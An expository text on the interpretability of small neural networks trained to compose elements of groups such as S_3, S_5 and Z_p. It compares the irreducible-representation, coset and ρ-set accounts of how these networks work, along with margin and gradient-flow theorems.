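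### The permutations of three objects

The smallest non-commutative group is S_3, the six ways of rearranging three objects. It is the same group as D_3, since the symmetries of an equilateral triangle are exactly the rearrangements of its corners. The product ab means "first b, then a", and the order matters.

S_3 has three irreps. The trivial one sends every permutation to 1. The sign irrep sends swaps of two objects to −1 and the other permutations to 1. The third sends each permutation to the 2-by-2 matrix that moves the corners of an equilateral triangle in the same way.

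| Permutations | Sign | 2-by-2 matrix | Trace of the matrix | Objects left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | Identity | 2 | 3 |
| Three swaps | −1 | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| Two three-cycles | 1 | Rotation by 120 degrees | −1 | 0 |

An irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, and each entry is a function on the group. The entries of all irreps form a basis for these functions, so the squared dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group. For S_3 this gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For S_5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, the dimensions are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and their squares add up to 120.

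The task's symmetries are now multiplications instead of shifts. Replacing a with ga and b with bh changes the answer from ab to g(ab)h, and replacing a with ak and b with k⁻¹b leaves the answer unchanged. The first input can therefore be multiplied on either side. If the Gram matrix of its weights commutes with all these multiplications, then by Schur's lemma it has one eigenvalue for each irrep of S_3, with multiplicities 1, 1 and 4. The symmetry singles out a four-dimensional space of functions, but no particular direction within it. The corresponding space for Z_p is the plane spanned by a cosine and a sine.

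### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose group elements in three steps:

1. The input weights turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some irrep ρ.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each answer c the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) as its score.

The trace of an irrep's matrix, called its character, is largest for the identity matrix, so the right answer c = ab gets the highest score. With the two-dimensional irrep of S_3, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong ones score 0 or −1. For a frequency k in Z_p, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), the form of score that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer.

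The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely had 128 ReLU neurons and learned S_5. Its table of input weights had rank 17 out of a possible 120. Sixteen of these dimensions belonged to the standard irrep and one to the sign irrep. The standard irrep is what remains of the 5-by-5 permutation matrices after removing the constant direction. Of the neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep and two were never active. The characters of these two irreps explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores.

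The evidence is weakest for the second step. Only 11 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' activity came from ρ(ab), compared with 77 per cent from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Removing the ρ(ab) part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing at random, so the network depends on it, but this doesn't show how the ReLU neurons produce it.

Across 50 runs on S_5, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The other four-dimensional irrep (the standard one multiplied by the sign) and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues also trained small networks and transformers on six other groups. They concluded that the method was the same in every case, but the choice of irreps was partly arbitrary.

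For addition modulo a prime, renaming the numbers gives every frequency an equal chance. S_5 has no such symmetry, because any renaming of its elements that preserves products replaces each x with gxg⁻¹ for some fixed g, which leaves every irrep unchanged up to a change of basis. The irreps can therefore have unequal chances, and symmetry doesn't determine them.

### The same networks described by cosets

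In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up to train 128 networks on S_5 and 100 on S_6, each on 40 per cent of the pairs. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, where the matrices are just 1 and −1, and explained the networks through cosets instead.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. In S_3, the permutations that leave 1 in place form a subgroup H, which consists of the identity and the swap of 2 and 3. A left coset of H consists of the products σh for a fixed σ and every h in H. It contains the two permutations that send 1 to the same place as σ does, so S_3 splits into three left cosets of two elements each. A right coset consists of the products hσ instead.

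A neuron can use cosets to check where a product sends one object. Give the three places the values t = (1, 0, −1), and let the neuron's weights be

u(a) = t(a⁻¹(3)) and v(b) = −t(b(1))

where b(1) is the place to which b sends 1, and a⁻¹(3) is the place from which a sends something to 3. The product ab sends 1 to 3 exactly when these two places are the same, and only then do the weights cancel. The weight v depends only on the left coset of b and u only on a right coset of a. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron of this kind for S_5 with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Enough such neurons, for different pairs of places, identify the whole permutation.

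To look for cosets, they searched all 156 subgroups of S_5 for the one that best described each neuron. Their measure adds up the variance of the weights within each coset and divides the sum by the total variance, so it is 0 if the weights are constant within each coset. More than 99 per cent of neurons in the S_5 and S_6 networks scored below 1, most of them below a millionth. In 126 of the 128 networks for S_5, removing the neurons that scored 1 or more had no effect on accuracy.

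### Why a Fourier transform can't separate the accounts

The construction of the neuron above does not use irreps, but its weights lie entirely in the two-dimensional irrep of S_3. Each coset contains one permutation of each sign, so the weights have no component in the sign irrep. The values 1, 0 and −1 add up to zero, so the weights have no component in the trivial irrep either.

The same happens in larger groups. If a function is constant on the cosets of H, every term of its Fourier coefficient at an irrep ρ has the sum of ρ(h) over all h in H as a factor. That sum is a multiple of the projection onto the vectors that every ρ(h) leaves unchanged. If zero is the only such vector, the coefficient is zero. A large subgroup leaves few irreps. Once the mean is removed, the subgroup of S_5 that keeps one object in place leaves only the standard irrep. The two-element subgroup generated by one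 swap leaves five irreps, none with more than 31 per cent of the total.

We can't use the scores to distinguish the accounts either. Suppose a network scores c by counting the objects that ab and c send to the same place. This is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. For S_3, it is one more than the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard irrep, as the table shows, and the same holds for any S_n. A network that counts matches therefore gives the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, up to an additive constant.

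The weights are more informative, because a function can use one irrep without being constant on cosets. For example, the trace of the two-dimensional irrep equals 2 only at the identity. Every subgroup contains the identity and is one of its own cosets, so the trace can't be constant on all the cosets of a subgroup with two or more elements. The weights of real networks are nearly constant on cosets, which the account of Chughtai and colleagues doesn't predict.

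But coset structure doesn't imply that a neuron will have only one irrep. Many subgroups of S_5 allow several, and Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why each neuron still ends up with one. They suspect margin maximization is responsible.

Their interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss, which they count in favour of cosets. But the replacement also kept accuracy at 100 per cent when He and colleagues tried it on addition modulo 23, where there are no cosets to use.

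### Corners of a triangle

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a description that includes both. They look for a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute, which they call a ρ-set. The three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set for S_3, and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form one for the standard irrep of S_5.

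Let q₁, q₂, … be the vectors of the set and r one further vector. In the networks that fit the description, there is a neuron for each pair (i, j), with weights

u(a) = q_iᵀρ(a)r, v(b) = −rᵀρ(b)q_j and w(c) = −q_iᵀρ(c)q_j

up to scale. These weights use a single irrep, and u and v are constant on cosets because several permutations send a corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function with both properties has this form. The two earlier teams had each described one half of it.

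For S_3 this takes nine ReLU neurons, none of which has to multiply matrices. If the products of r with the three corners are 1, 0 and −1, the neuron for i = 3 and j = 1 is the one built from cosets above. Up to a constant, the sum of all nine neurons gives the right answer a score of 0, two of the wrong answers −1 and the other three −2.

The example also shows that such a network has only part of the task's symmetry. Multiplying a on the left or b on the right only exchanges neurons, so the scores move with the answer. Replacing a with ak and b with k⁻¹b leaves the product ab unchanged but changes r. The right answer keeps its score, but a wrong answer's score can go from −1 to −2. With the trace formula, all the scores would stay the same under this replacement.

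The sizes of the ρ-sets may explain why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign, although both have dimension four. The standard irrep's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons. The other irrep needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking all the irreps of S_5 by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the networks learned them.

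### Measuring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues test an explanation by using it to prove that a network is accurate. Their program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the idealized network prefers the right answer. For their own explanation, one input pair is enough, because the symmetry makes this number the same for all pairs.
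3. For each pair, it finds an upper limit on how much the real scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the preference is larger than the limit. The real network must get these right.

A guarantee based on a wrong explanation is still true, but weak. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than checking every pair. Checking every pair takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size, while the method based on the explanation takes time proportional to the square.

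In tests on 100 networks trained on S_5, checking every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network on average, while the proof based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of these failures occurred because r differed between neurons of the same circuit or because some pairs (i, j) were missing.

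The proof based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues don't consider this a refutation, because the coset account leaves many details of the weights unspecified and they may have allowed for worse cases than necessary. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe and got qualitatively similar results, so the interventions can't confirm that account. All the networks in the study, including those without a guarantee, used single irreps and were nearly constant on cosets, so these two properties together don't explain how a network gets its answers.

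### The largest margin for other groups

None of this explains why training should produce single irreps. Morwani and colleagues extend their margin theorem to groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices. Their Theorem 9 shows that in every network with the largest margin, each neuron uses one irrep and every nontrivial irrep appears. The theorem again assumes squared activations, the L_{2,3} norm and the full table. It also requires at least 2·Σd³ neurons, where d is an irrep's dimension and the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps. That is 18 neurons for S_3 and 1,190 for S_5.

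The theorem has a further condition, which modular addition didn't need. For every element g other than the identity,

Σ d^{3/2}·χ(g) < 0

where χ(g) is the trace of g's matrix and the sum again runs over the nontrivial irreps.

The condition is that the weights the proof uses to average over wrong answers are positive. If the weights were equal, the best neuron of an irrep of dimension d would have an average margin proportional to 1/√d. One-dimensional irreps would then have the largest margin, but the only nontrivial one in S_3 is the sign, which is the same for every swap. The proof therefore uses unequal weights, chosen so that the best neurons of all irreps have the same average margin. In S_3, a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a swap gets a weight of 15.0 per cent, and one that differs by a three-cycle gets 27.5 per cent.

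The symmetric groups up to S_5 satisfy the condition, though S_5 does so narrowly. For a cycle of all five objects, the sum is 1 − 16 + 14.7, or about −0.3. If a group fails the condition, each neuron in a largest-margin network still uses one irrep, but the network as a whole uses only some of them.

In an experiment on S_5 with squared activations and the L_{2,3} penalty, the margin approached the predicted value and each neuron ended up with a single irrep. Higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons. The ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues usually learned only two irreps of the same group. As with the transformer for modular addition, the prediction that each neuron has a single irrep holds beyond the theorem's assumptions, but the prediction that all irreps appear does not.

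### Gradient flow and rank-one coefficients

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* treats training itself, for any finite group. At an irrep of dimension d, each of a neuron's three weight lists has a Fourier coefficient that is a d-by-d matrix. Theorem 4.3 states that, with probability one over the random start, two things happen to every neuron:

- All coefficients go to zero except those of one nontrivial irrep and its complex conjugate.
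- The three remaining matrices û, v̂ and ŵ have rank one, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two, as in ŵ = λ·v̂û.

A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so for a real irrep, u has the form xᵀρ(a)y, where the vectors x and y replace the full matrix.

The proof shows that training increases the sum of d·tr(ŵ*v̂û) over the nontrivial irreps, where * denotes the conjugate transpose. This is the matrix version of the sum û(k)·v̂(k)·ŵ(−k) from modular addition. Each term is again a product of three weights, so the sum is lower when a neuron's length is split between two irreps or between two directions inside one irrep. This is why the rank falls to one. The flow could also stop at other points, but some of them attract only a set of starting weights with probability zero, and the rest are unstable.

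The theorem assumes the same idealized training as the paper's results for commutative groups, with squared activations, every pair in the training set and scores held near zero. Because the scores are small, a simpler loss can replace the cross-entropy. The theorem describes where the flow ends up under this simpler loss, but the paper's proof that real training stays close to the flow covers only a limited time. For non-commutative groups, the paper also doesn't prove that the trained network gets every product right.

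The main experiment used a non-commutative group with 21 elements, built from Z_7 and Z_3. It has three one-dimensional irreps and a conjugate pair of three-dimensional ones. Each of the 20 neurons shown in the paper had one irrep and its conjugate. During training, the second singular value of the coefficients shrank towards zero relative to the first, the three matrices aligned as predicted, and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

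The neurons of Wu and colleagues have exactly this aligned form, although their networks used ReLU and were trained with weight decay. Each weight list is built from two of the three vectors q_i, r and q_j, but Theorem 4.3 does not explain why two of these vectors should be corners. Rotating the three vectors separately leaves the sum unchanged, and the random initialisation has no preferred direction, so the vectors should be able to point in any direction. The weights would then generally differ for every permutation instead of being constant on cosets. The coset structure must therefore have another cause, and ReLU is the obvious candidate.

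The theorem also does not determine which irrep a neuron learns. One-dimensional irreps can reach the highest value of the sum, yet in an experiment on S_4 the neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps more often. The paper attributes this to the random initial weights. An irrep of dimension d takes up d² dimensions of the weight space, so higher-dimensional irreps make up a larger share of the initial weights. In S_3, the two-dimensional irrep accounts for two-thirds of the weights' initial squared length on average.

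The rule of Marchetti and colleagues instead favours low-dimensional irreps. But their rule concerns the order in which a network learns the irreps, while the count for S_4 measures how many neurons end up with each, so both can be right. They also say that the preference is slight for products of two elements, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues found no strict order by dimension.

### What is left to choose in Z_p

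Cosets can't replace irreps as the explanation for modular addition. If p is prime, the only subgroups of Z_p are {0} and the whole group, so a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup larger than {0} is constant everywhere. The neurons for addition modulo 23 were still waves. Modulo 15, the wave of frequency 5 is constant on the cosets of such a subgroup because it depends only on the input a modulo 3, but the waves of frequency 1, 2, 4 and 7 are not. The network trained on addition modulo 15 learned all seven frequencies about equally often.

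The other groups also show how much a neuron's weights can vary within a single irrep. In the standard irrep of S_5, each weight list has 16 free numbers, which form a 4-by-4 matrix, and two teams studying similar networks could disagree about what those numbers meant. In Z_p the irreps are one-dimensional, so the matrix becomes a single complex number with an amplitude and a phase. Every nonzero number has rank one, and the alignment of the three matrices reduces to φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. An aligned neuron in the standard irrep of S_5 has nine free angles apart from its size, three for each of its three directions in four-dimensional space, compared with two free phases for a single-frequency neuron.
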